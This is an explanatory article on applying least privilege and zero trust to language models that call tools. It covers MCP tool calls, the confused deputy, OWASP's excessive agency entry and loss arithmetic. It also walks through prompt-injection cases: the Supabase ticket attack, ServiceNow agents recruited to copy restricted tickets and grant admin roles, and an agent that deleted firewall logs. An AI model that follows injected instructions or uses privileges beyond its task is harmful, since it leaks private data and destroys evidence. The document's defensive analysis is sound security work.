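# Least privilege and zero trust for language models that call privileged tools

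## How a language model calls a tool and where its privileges come from

Least privilege and zero trust are computer security principles that predate today's language models. They are relevant to language models because developers now connect the models to software that can read records, run code, send messages and change settings. A privilege is the right to perform a given action on a given resource, such as reading one table in a database. Least privilege means that a component holds only the privileges its current task needs. Zero trust means that a system checks each request against identity, context and policy, and accepts none merely because of where it comes from.

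On its own, a large language model only takes in text and produces text that continues it. To let it look up an order or send an email, a developer gives it tools, which are functions it can call through a host program. The host program sends text to the model, reads its output and runs the tool calls. An extension, which some vendors call a plugin, provides one or more tools and connects them to other systems. The backend is the database, service or operating system that a tool acts on.

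### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a customer of an online shop asks in the shop's chat window where order 4471 is. The steps below follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a specification for offering tools to language models. MCP's *Tools* (2026) sets out the messages, and its *Architecture* (2026) describes the parts that exchange them. In MCP's terms, the extension is a "server", and the host program consists of a "host" with one "client" for each server.

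1. The host program asks the extension which tools it has. For each tool the extension returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. Here there is one tool, `get_order`, and it takes an order number.
2. The host program puts the tool list, the developer's standing instructions and the customer's question together and sends them to the model.
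3. The model produces a short piece of structured text with the name `get_order` and the argument 4471. Nothing has touched the order database yet.
4. The host program reads that text and decides whether to act on it. If it does, it sends the extension a message like this:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_order",
              "arguments": { "order_id": "4471" } } }
```

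5. The extension runs its own code. It connects to the order database with a credential, for instance a password that the shop's developers stored in its configuration, and asks for order 4471.
6. The database checks the credential and returns the record. The extension passes the record back to the host program, which adds it to the text in front of the model.
7. The model produces a sentence for the customer about where the parcel is.

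When a call fails, perhaps because the order number contains a letter, the extension returns an error message. Under MCP's guidance, clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can try again with different arguments. The error is then added to the model's input as text, and the loop repeats.

The model never holds the database password, so what it can do depends on the software around it. The database grants access based only on the extension's account. If that account can read every order in the shop and the model outputs order number 4472 instead of 4471, the extension retrieves a stranger's order. This error gives the model no new privilege, because the extension's account could already read that order. Similarly, if the model outputs "delete all orders", nothing happens unless some piece of software has both a function that deletes orders and an account with permission to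 delete them.

The credential matters even more under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where the host enforces security policy and keeps the full conversation, and an extension should receive only the context it needs. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means that an extension asked for order 4472 cannot check whether the customer wanted that order or the number came from something else. It has the tool name, the arguments and whatever credential came with the request. It also cannot rely on an earlier exchange, because the protocol's July 2026 release removed sessions. Each request now travels on its own and carries its protocol version, client identity and client capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the release post's example, the identity is a name and version number ("my-app", 1.0) that the client fills in itself, so it cannot replace a credential.

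### Authentication, authorization and the confused deputy

Authentication and authorization are easy to confuse. The glossary in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds such grants and is therefore accountable for their use. In the shop, the database authenticates the extension by its password and finds that its account is authorized to read orders. Both checks correctly succeed for order 4472, but the shop doesn't check whether this customer may see that order.

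Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, described the same gap in a system without AI. A confused deputy is a program led by a less privileged requester to use its greater privilege on the requester's behalf. Hardy's example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write to files in that directory. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler's licence covered that file, so the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

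Hardy finds fault with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. He attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon had applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify an object and prove the right to use it. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file, and could not have directed output to the billing file without a ticket for it.

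An extension with a shop-wide database account is this kind of deputy, and a language model gives the requester more control over it. Tymshare's user controlled a file name, and fixed code determined what the compiler did with it. Text that reaches a model can affect both which tool the host program runs and every argument. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of an earlier tool call. An attacker who uses indirect injection doesn't need an account on the system.

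The Model Context Protocol (MCP) applies Hardy's distinction between a name and a capability in its advice to tool builders. An extension that maintains a shopping basket across several calls returns an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model repeats in later calls. Where callers log in, MCP describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it, because anyone who can influence the model's text may be able to swap the identifier for another. Where callers do not log in, possession of the identifier is the only proof of authorization, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

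### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, argue that developers should apply them deliberately to agents, meaning models that call tools repeatedly to complete a task. Under least privilege, one of the eight, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when a privilege has been misused. Developers can apply the principle without knowing why a component might fail. This suits language models because a bad output may be caused by an attack, an ambiguous request or an ordinary mistake, and often nobody can tell which.

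Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the access right may have changed since then. In the shop, complete mediation means checking that the customer owns the order on the fifth lookup in a conversation as well as the first.

Neither least privilege nor zero trust can replace the other. A database account that can only read orders cannot delete them, but without a check on each call, it still exposes everyone's orders. And checking each call achieves nothing if the policy permits everything.

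### Two meanings of zero trust

The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for people who design company and government networks. Those networks had traditionally relied on a perimeter, with a firewall to keep outsiders out. Anyone logged in on the inside could reach many systems, so an attacker who got past the firewall could move about almost freely. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, publicized the case against relying on perimeters in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester.

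Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for reducing uncertainty in "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network presumed to be already compromised. Their architecture places two components between the requester and the resource. The policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and may take into account the requester's identity, the state of the device, the time, the location and past behaviour. The policy enforcement point carries out that decision by opening, monitoring or closing the connection. Requesters include applications and other non-human entities, so the architecture also covers agents.

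Rose and colleagues call everything behind the last enforcement point the implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport boarding area, where everyone counts as screened after passing through one checkpoint. An enforcement point cannot apply policy to what happens beyond it, so they want the zone to be as small as possible and the enforcement point as close to the resource as possible. In the shop example, if the only check is at the customer's login to the chat window, the model, the host program, the extension and the database are all in the zone. Putting an enforcement point directly in front of the order database leaves only the database there.

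Two details limit how much an agent's designer can take from the NIST text alone. The definition refers to per-request decisions, but one of the tenets grants access per session and allows the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently". This is looser than complete mediation, which matters because an agent may read a hostile web page between calls while the same user stays logged in. Rose and colleagues also restrict their tenets to work within an organization or with its partners, and exclude anonymous public services. A shop may be able to apply some of these policies to registered customers, but the tenets do not cover anonymous visitors to its chatbot.

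OWASP, a nonprofit organization that publishes lists of common software risks, uses "zero trust" in a narrower sense. Its entry *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers software that passes on a model's output without adequate validation. The first recommendation is to treat the model "as any other user, adopting a zero-trust approach", and to validate the responses that go from the model to backend functions. This advice concerns the content of the output. A web developer should not paste a model's output straight into a database command, just as they would not paste in a stranger's form entry.

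The two senses of zero trust address different faults. Output validation rejects an order number that contains a database command, but it accepts 4472, a well-formed order number that belongs to another customer. A policy decision point with access to order ownership records rejects 4472, but it may miss a malicious string in an argument of a call that the customer is entitled to make. Validating every output therefore implements only half of zero trust. OWASP recommends the other half without calling it zero trust. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the entry on systems with too much functionality, permission or autonomy, advises developers to put authorization in the downstream systems rather than leave it to the model. More recent guidance for companies tends towards the architectural sense. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) describes a tiered zero trust architecture and, according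 to the news site ForkLog, refers to the NIST publication.

### Why ordinary access control fits models poorly

For decades, access control has relied on the assumption that a program's instructions come from its developer and its data from everyone else. A language model receives both as text in a single stream. Zhang and colleagues compare this with the way ordinary computers keep code and data in the same memory, which they identify as a root cause of software vulnerabilities. Instructions and data are even harder to separate in text, because the user would want the model to follow some instructions that come from outside. A tool's description, for example, is outside text that has to change the model's behaviour for the model to use the tool.

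In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a user asking an agent to summarize issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent opens the issue, finds that it depends on another and summarizes both. Content on the page has changed the agent's task, probably in a way the user likes, and an injected instruction on the same page would act through the same mechanism. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the triggering text came from and how far the task changed, but current agents keep poor track of the text's origin.

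The basic argument for putting the policy decision point in ordinary software outside the model is that a model acting as the guard will sometimes fail, even though it has the whole conversation to go on. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a guard which correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one in a hundred would get through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may well do better than that.

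The second difficulty is giving that software a policy. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. When the user asks the agent to comment on issue 745, least privilege means that it may open that issue, write in its comment box and access nothing else in GitLab. When the user then asks for a summary, the agent should lose permission to write. A person or program has to derive these limits from the user's words each time the task changes, and by then the conversation may already contain text from strangers. Starting a new conversation is safe but discards what the agent has learned.

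Most access control systems grant privileges in advance. Let $N(t)$ be the privileges that task $t$ needs. An account that serves tasks $t_1, \dots, t_n$ without any change to its permissions must hold all of $N(t_1) \cup \dots \cup N(t_n)$, so during any one task it also holds every privilege in that union that the task doesn't need. This surplus is small for a single-purpose program, but for a general assistant it grows with every tool the developer adds. For example, an office assistant that uses one such account to summarize email, book rooms and pay invoices can pay invoices while it reads an email from a stranger.

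## How extra privilege widens the damage of one wrong output

Extra privileges do no harm until an output uses one. In an example from OWASP's entry on improper output handling, a general-purpose model writes a chatbot's answers and passes them unchecked to an extension. The extension also offers administrative functions meant for a different, privileged model. One of the chatbot's responses causes the extension to shut down for maintenance.

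OWASP doesn't explain how an answer turns into a shutdown, but the online shop can supply the missing steps. Suppose the shop's support chatbot delivers its answers through an extension with two functions. The reply function, `send_reply`, shows a message to the customer. The maintenance function, `start_maintenance`, takes the extension offline. Only the shop's operations assistant, a separate model for staff, is supposed to call it, before software updates. The chatbot's host program forwards whatever the model produces, because its developer assumed that the output would always look like this:

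```json
{ "function": "send_reply",
  "arguments": { "text": "Your parcel arrives on Tuesday." } }
```

One afternoon the model produces this instead:

```json
{ "function": "start_maintenance", "arguments": {} }
```

The extension looks up the function name, finds a match and runs it, which takes the chat down for every customer using it. The result is the same whether someone asked if the site would be down for maintenance that evening and the model mistook the question for a request, or an attacker planted an instruction in a product review.

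Now suppose the extension contains only the reply function. The model makes the same mistake, but the extension returns an error because it doesn't have the function the model called, and one customer waits longer for an answer.

OWASP classifies the example as improper output handling because nothing checked the chatbot's response before it reached the extension. It compares this kind of flaw to giving users indirect access to additional functionality, and the shop's chatbot does exactly that, since anyone who can influence its text can reach a function reserved for staff. An output check would have prevented this, but it would have had much less to catch if the maintenance function had been outside the extension. Where that function sits is a matter of excessive agency.

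### Three causes of excessive agency

OWASP defines excessive agency as a vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated LLM outputs, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Usually, the model has made something up or has received a prompt injection from a malicious user, a compromised extension or another agent. OWASP attributes the vulnerability to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy, often in combination.

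Functionality is excessive when the tools can do more than the job requires. A developer who wants a model to read documents may pick a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. Another may try out a plugin during development, switch to a better one and leave the old one connected. An extension meant to run one particular operating system command may also accept others. The maintenance function in the chatbot's extension is another example of excessive functionality.

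A tool has excessive permissions when the account it uses can do more than the tool needs. OWASP gives the example of an extension that only reads from a database but logs in with an account that can also insert, update and delete records. In another OWASP example, an extension that should open only the current user's documents connects with an account that can open everyone's.

Autonomy is excessive when a high-impact action goes ahead without independent verification or approval, such as when an extension deletes a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

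All three appear in OWASP's mailbox scenario. A personal assistant summarizes a user's incoming email. It needs to read messages, but the plugin that its developer chose can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction. The model reads it, searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. OWASP lists three repairs:

- An extension that can only read mail removes the excess functionality.
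- A login with a read-only scope removes the excess permission. The scope is the set of actions and resources that an access token permits, so the mail service itself would refuse to send.
- A rule that the user must review each drafted message and press "send" removes the excess autonomy.

Removing either the send function or the permission to send would stop this attack, but removing both is useful because the two protections fail in different circumstances. An extension without a send function offers no protection if its token permits sending and an attacker steals the token. A read-only token helps only as long as the developer remembers to keep it read-only, and the next feature request may well be for automatic replies, which require permission to send. The user's review leaves the ability to send in place and relies on a person to notice something wrong in a message that the model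 wrote. OWASP adds that limiting how many messages the assistant can send per hour would reduce the damage without preventing the attack.

### The procurement agent

Security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) described a larger hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. An organization sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and it reviews these permissions only once, when the agent goes live. Other agents gradually start relying on the first agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the first agent's workflow and inherits that agent's privileges. The attacker can alter contracts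 and approve payments without setting off an alert.

The organization presumably rated the tool as low-risk because of what the tool did by itself, without considering the agent connected to it. A component's value to an attacker depends on the privileges the attacker can reach through it, so a harmless currency converter becomes a high-value target once an agent that can pay invoices reads its results.

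The agencies add that the fraudulent payments go out under a trusted agent's identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and delay detection. This complicates the investigation and also increases the loss, since an intruder who can approve one payment an hour does three times as much damage in three days as in one. The agencies say that the privileges of agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". That is a little too strong, because risk also depends on how often bad outputs occur. One formula can combine privilege and frequency.

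### The arithmetic of expected loss

Let $N$ be the number of runs in a month, $p$ the chance that a run ends in a bad output, and $\bar{L}$ the mean loss from a bad output given the privileges behind the tools. The expected monthly loss is

$$E = N \cdot p \cdot \bar{L}.$$

All figures in the following example are illustrative. The shop's chatbot handles 10,000 runs a month and produces one bad output per 1,000, so the shop should expect ten. If it adds a filter that stops 99% of them, the expected number falls to 0.1. The chance that at least one gets through in a month is

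$$1 - (1 - 0.001 \times 0.01)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Over a year, the same calculation gives about 70%. A shop that could not survive one badly timed maintenance shutdown would be unwise to rely on this filter alone.

Privileges affect the formula through $\bar{L}$. Suppose 90% of bad outputs are just wrong answers, 9% show the customer a stranger's order and 1% name the maintenance function. If the chatbot has read-only access to orders, it can cause only the first two kinds of loss, but if it has administrative access, an output that names the maintenance function can also cause a shutdown.

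| Result of the bad output | Share of bad outputs | Loss each time | Contribution to the mean, read-only | Contribution to the mean, administrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 90% | $5 | $4.50 | $4.50 |
| Stranger's order shown | 9% | $200 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| Extension shut down | 1% | $20,000 | $0 | $200.00 |
| Mean loss per bad output | | | $22.50 | $222.50 |

Ten bad outputs a month cost $225 with read-only access and $2,225 with administrative access. The shutdown accounts for nine tenths of the expected loss with administrative access, but it happens about once every ten months, so a developer who tests the chatbot for a few weeks will probably not see it.

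These shares describe accidents. An attacker who can steer the output will pick the most damaging function available, so the loss per attack should be estimated from the worst outcome rather than the average. If attackers caused all ten bad outputs, the shop would lose $2,000 with read-only access and $200,000 with administrative access. The maintenance function therefore multiplies the loss from attacks by a hundred, compared with ten for accidents.

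For accidents, the filter cuts the administrative chatbot's loss from $2,225 to about $22, a larger reduction than removing the maintenance function without adding a filter. For attacks, either measure alone brings the loss to $2,000. But the filter's 99% figure comes from the inputs the developer tested, and an attacker can look for others. Removing the function works even against inputs that nobody has thought of. It also lowers the worst single loss from $20,000 to $200, while the filter leaves it at $20,000. The shop can do both, in which case the reductions multiply.

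The assumed rate of one in 1,000 needs care as well. Developers test new models against prompt injection and publish results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Such a result is the chance $s$ that an attack succeeds once the model has read it. It is not $p$, because most runs contain no attack. If $a$ is the share of runs that contain one and $p_0$ the rate of ordinary mistakes, then roughly

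$$p \approx p_0 + a \cdot s.$$

If one run in 100 contained hostile text and 5% of attacks succeeded, injection would cause one bad output per 2,000 runs, half the assumed rate. If only one run in 10,000 did, injection would cause one per 200,000. A shop can measure its number of runs and estimate its losses, but attackers determine $a$ and can change it overnight.

The 9.5% figure also assumes that bad outputs are independent, and often they won't be. If the chatbot reads the same poisoned product review in 200 conversations, it may fail in most of them. The expected loss doesn't change if the overall failure rate stays the same, because expectations add whether or not failures are independent. But the losses come together, so the shop has many months with small losses and one with a very large loss. For a small business, this may be worse than losing the same total evenly over time.

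### When harmless permissions combine

The table treats each function separately, which understates the problem. Suppose an agent can read a company's private files and post on its public website. Reading the files is tolerable if nothing leaves the company, and posting is tolerable if the agent has only public material to post. With both permissions, the agent can publish the private files, even though a reviewer who checked each permission separately would have approved both.

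The mailbox assistant has the same structure, with reading and sending as the two halves. Removing the send function helps only if no other tool can send information out. A developer who lets the chat window display images also gives the model a way to send information out, and this may not appear on anyone's list of permissions. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's review of OWASP's latest list, the entry on output handling now covers chat windows that automatically fetch external resources mentioned in a model's output. If a model's answer includes the address of an image on an attacker's server, with stolen text in the address, the user's browser sends that text when it requests the image.

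The number of tool combinations grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs, and some leaks involve three tools. Combinations are even harder to check for leaks when there are several agents, since one agent may read private files and write a summary to a shared folder, and another may post from that folder.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such combinations before anything runs. This is a static analysis: its input is the list of what each agent may do, and it doesn't observe any agent at work. Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the root, then divisions, departments and so on down to single resources. The distance between two actions $a$ and $b$ on different resources, which he calls the compositional blast radius, is

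$$d(a,b) = F \cdot 2^{-(2D+1)}.$$

Here $D$ is the depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both resources, counting the root as 0. $F$ is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the more sensitive resource. Two resources in the same small team are close together, and the distance before the multiplier quadruples with each level that their smallest shared unit is higher in the tree. The idea is that an agent whose permissions span distant parts of a company can bring together resources that the company keeps apart.

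For the agent that can read private files and post publicly, $D = 0$ if the two resources are in different top-level divisions. Parisel's worked example assigns a multiplier of 1.75 to several sensitive resources. With that multiplier, the distance is $1.75 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.875$. This exceeds the example's limit of 0.5 on what one agent may span, so the analysis would flag this agent.

Parisel represents multiple agents as a graph. An arrow runs from agent $U$ to agent $V$ if $U$ can either write to a resource that $V$ reads or exchange messages with $V$, and the largest distance between their relevant actions reaches a threshold $\theta$ that the company chooses. He treats messages as influence in both directions because an agent that delegates a task also reads the answer, which may contain an injected instruction. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it may do itself plus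 everything that the agents it can reach by following the arrows may do.

A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy exceeds the individual limit, the company has explicitly authorized every arrow, and no group of agents contains collusion. Parisel uses "collusion" for harmful combinations, whether or not any agent intends them.

One case in the worked example shows what the last condition adds. A requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue. A deciding agent reads the queue and writes decisions, and a favourable decision gives the requesting agent access to a release. Both agents span a distance of about 0.22, well within the limit of 0.5, but the analysis flags the pair because the requesting agent can shape the evidence for a decision about its own access. Auditors have long worried about employees who approve their own expenses, and the graph reveals the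 same pattern here, even though two programs and a queue separate the request from the approval.

Parisel's measure has a serious limitation for the shop's chatbot. It assigns a distance of zero to any two actions on the same resource, so it does not distinguish reading a record from deleting it. If the shop entered its extension as one resource, the reply function and the maintenance function would be at distance zero, and the measure would not flag an agent that had both. Parisel acknowledges the limitation and leaves a scale of operation severity to future work. Until then, the shop has to catch such cases through an ordinary review of each permission.

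The warnings also depend heavily on the threshold $\theta$. In the example, the arrow from the requesting agent to the deciding agent has a value of 0.21875, exactly equal to $\theta$. A slightly higher threshold would remove both the arrow and the warning about the pair. Approval loops within a single department have much smaller distances, so the threshold can easily exclude them. Parisel also leaves out time and the order of events, and he has not tested how many of the flagged combinations in a real company are dangerous. His analysis looks most useful for deciding which permissions people should examine together.

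### OWASP's rankings of 2025 and 2026

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models suggests that practitioners now worry more about what a model can do. In the August 2026 edition, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth.

| Risk | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
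| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. Invicti reports that for 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. The vote counted for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The vote and the incident data agreed on excessive agency.

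Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work so hard against injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the data cannot confirm it, because a rare problem and a well-defended one would both leave few records. Classification could also contribute, since an injection that ends in a deleted database might be recorded as a deletion.

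Misinformation showed the opposite pattern: voters rated it near the bottom of the scale, but it was near the top in the incident record. This is perhaps the more useful finding for privileged tools, because a false output does more harm once software acts on it. It fits OWASP's definition of excessive agency, which applies regardless of what makes the model malfunction. A company that prepares only for attackers will overlook the harm a model can cause by mistake.

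The ranking cannot supply values for the loss formula. A count of incidents has no denominator, so it gives no rate per run, and a vulnerability database may include flaws that nobody exploited. Output handling's drop to last place in 2026 does not mean developers can stop checking outputs, because ranks are relative and the scope of that entry grew. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, compares the editions and finds that the excessive agency entry gained little new content. It concludes that a known risk has begun to show up in practice as more companies deploy agents.

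A diagram in the new edition probably shows how the risks relate better than the ranks do. According to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), it has three rings. The outer ring contains points of entry, including prompt injection. The middle ring contains risks that transmit and amplify an attack, including excessive agency and improper output handling. The centre contains the final harms, such as the loss of confidential data. The shop's shutdown follows this path when an attacker starts it. Planted text enters through a review, the unchecked output carries it to the extension, and the maintenance function shuts down the shop. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, reviewed the recommended countermeasures for all ten risks and counted six that rely on least privilege, authorization in the backend or checks at the point where software uses the output.

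### Would better models make the limits unnecessary?

If models keep improving, $p$ falls, and the expected loss falls in proportion. A model that made one hundredth as many bad outputs would cut the shop's expected loss as much as the 99% filter did. Limits on privilege also block some useful work, since an agent cannot do a task that needs a permission it lacks. Larry Maccherone, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, proposes "more agency — pointed at the right thing" as the remedy for excessive agency. He argues that restricting a system's agency leaves it less able to find and close its own security gaps.

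His argument is sound for an agent whose task is to repair software, because the agent needs permission to change software and least privilege allows whatever the task requires. Which permissions are excessive depends on the task, and the support chatbot doesn't need permission to shut anything down. The disagreement is about how well developers can predict what a task will need. If they predict badly, tight limits will block useful work, and for low-stakes, reversible actions a company may reasonably decide that the limits aren't worth the trouble.

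Lowering $p$ may not be enough on its own, because companies don't hold $N$ and $\bar{L}$ constant as it falls. They give more work and more authority to models they trust. If the shop gets a better chatbot, uses it for ten times as many runs and lets it issue refunds that raise the mean loss a hundredfold, the rate of bad outputs has to fall by a factor of 1,000 to keep the expected loss the same.

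Some of the damage has little to do with the quality of the model. The Five Eyes guidance describes an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence, because its permissions allow the deletion even though the user isn't in the privileged IT group. A more capable model might treat the request as suspicious, but old logs do sometimes need deleting, and the wording doesn't show whether this user is authorized to ask. Deciding that requires reliable information about the user's rights, and software that has this information can refuse the deletion without consulting the model. Similarly, an attacker who inherits the procurement agent's privileges through a compromised tool doesn't have to wait for the model to make a mistake.

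OWASP's project leads argue most strongly against relying on better models. "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", they write in the 2026 edition, advising developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, founder of the Top 10 list for language models, who also wants security to assume that AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled". Neither statement is a measurement, and a sceptic could object that few injections have been recorded. But even a very low rate of bad outputs is enough to justify removing the maintenance function from a shop chatbot's extension, because the chatbot doesn't need it.

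## Cases in which a model reached privileged functions

The online shop's badly timed shutdown is imaginary, but real products have failed in similar ways. Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers, companies and users published accounts of models that reached data or functions they should not have. In three of the five cases below, security researchers staged an attack to show that it worked. The other two were accidents. No outsider had to steal a password in any of the cases, because the model could already reach the privileged data or functions. The cases differ mainly in how the model got that access.

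### A Supabase assistant that could read every row

Supabase provides databases for web applications, many of which have only one or two developers. Its databases offer row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows of a table each account may see. For example, the rules can let customers see only their own support tickets. Supabase also publishes an MCP extension that lets a model query a database in SQL.

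The security firm General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an AI agent connected to a Supabase database, and the programmer Willison (2025) quotes its account. An attacker files a support ticket, as any customer can, that contains instructions for the agent. A developer then asks the agent, which runs in the code editor Cursor, to list the latest tickets, and it reads the instructions and follows them. The extension that connects the agent to the database logs in as `service_role`, an account that the row-level rules do not restrict. Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), describes how the agent fetches private data and writes it into a text field that the attacker can see.

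The attacker could not have read that data through a customer account, but the extension could. Like Tymshare's compiler, it used its own permissions on someone else's behalf. Willison calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. This extension provided all three by itself, so a reviewer looking for dangerous combinations of extensions would have missed it.

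Supabase disputed parts of the story, writing that no one had reported a leak of customer data through MCP and that MCP does not "bypass" row-level security, which remains fully enforced. It also conceded that the extension may run with higher privilege, as it did in this case. General Analysis had said that the `service_role` account bypasses the row-level security rules. The two descriptions are compatible, because the database applied its rules correctly and the rules exempted the account. The remedy for a developer is therefore to change the account rather than look for a fault in the rules.

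The company acknowledged that its defences had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. It had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had tested this on weaker models, which are easier to manipulate. It had also experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content.

An account that could read the ticket table and nothing else would have stopped the leak, because the model would have had no private data to copy. None of the three restrictions that Supabase described as already available does quite this:

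- Read-only mode blocks the write to the ticket, which closes the route that General Analysis used. The private rows can still enter the model's input, though, and any other tool that sends text could carry them out.
- Project-scoped mode confines queries to one project, which does not help when the tickets and the private data are in the same database.
- Feature groups restrict which tools the model can use, but not which tables those tools can read.

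Supabase listed access tokens with data-level permissions among its planned improvements. It mainly advised keeping agents away from production data, the live data that customers depend on. That would also have worked, but Supabase acknowledged that many people who build software with AI assistants develop directly on production databases.

### ServiceNow agents that could enlist one another

The assistant's account in the Supabase demonstration had more privileges than its task required. In Now Assist, the set of AI agents in ServiceNow's workplace software, the problem arose from agents passing work to each other.

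Companies use ServiceNow to handle internal requests, such as reports of IT faults. When one of its Now Assist agents cannot complete a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches for another agent that can. The search requires a model that supports it, and the second agent must be on the same team and marked as discoverable. AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello tested the feature, reports that all three conditions held by default. Both available models supported the search. Agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel joined one team automatically, often without anyone noticing, and publishing an agent made it discoverable.

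Costello deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. The first reads and summarizes incident tickets. The second can read, create and update records in any table that descends from the platform's general task table. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into this one before doing anything else, and to look for another agent if it could not do so itself.

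An administrator's routine request to the first agent set off the attack. The agent read the planted description and brought in the second agent, and the contents of the restricted ticket ended up in the ordinary user's ticket, where that user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello used more complex instructions to have an agent give a user the administrator role. Where the system could send outside email, he also sent data out that way.

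Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who starts the interaction, unless configured otherwise. This is usually sensible because it prevents an agent from doing more than its user could. Here the user was an administrator, but the instructions came from someone with hardly any rights. The access rules on the restricted ticket worked as designed. They blocked the ordinary user and admitted the administrator's agents, regardless of whose text had led the agents there.

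Both agents were stock products doing ordinary work, and the only malicious party was whoever wrote the ticket, so a company that searched its system for rogue agents would have found none. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* is therefore misleading when it summarizes the finding as malicious low-privileged agents recruiting more powerful ones.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that the model was not at fault, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". ServiceNow and Costello differ on how much the default settings are to blame. AppOmni's own account slightly weakens the case against the defaults, because the attack works only if the more powerful agent's tools run without supervision. Each tool has its own supervision setting, and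 the system-wide property that can override a tool's supervised setting is off by default.

AppOmni also had a commercial interest in reporting such attacks. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product for detecting and blocking them (AppOmni, 2025), which Costello's write-up recommends. The technical facts are still fairly secure, because ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. The demonstration does not show how many customers had the risky combination of settings.

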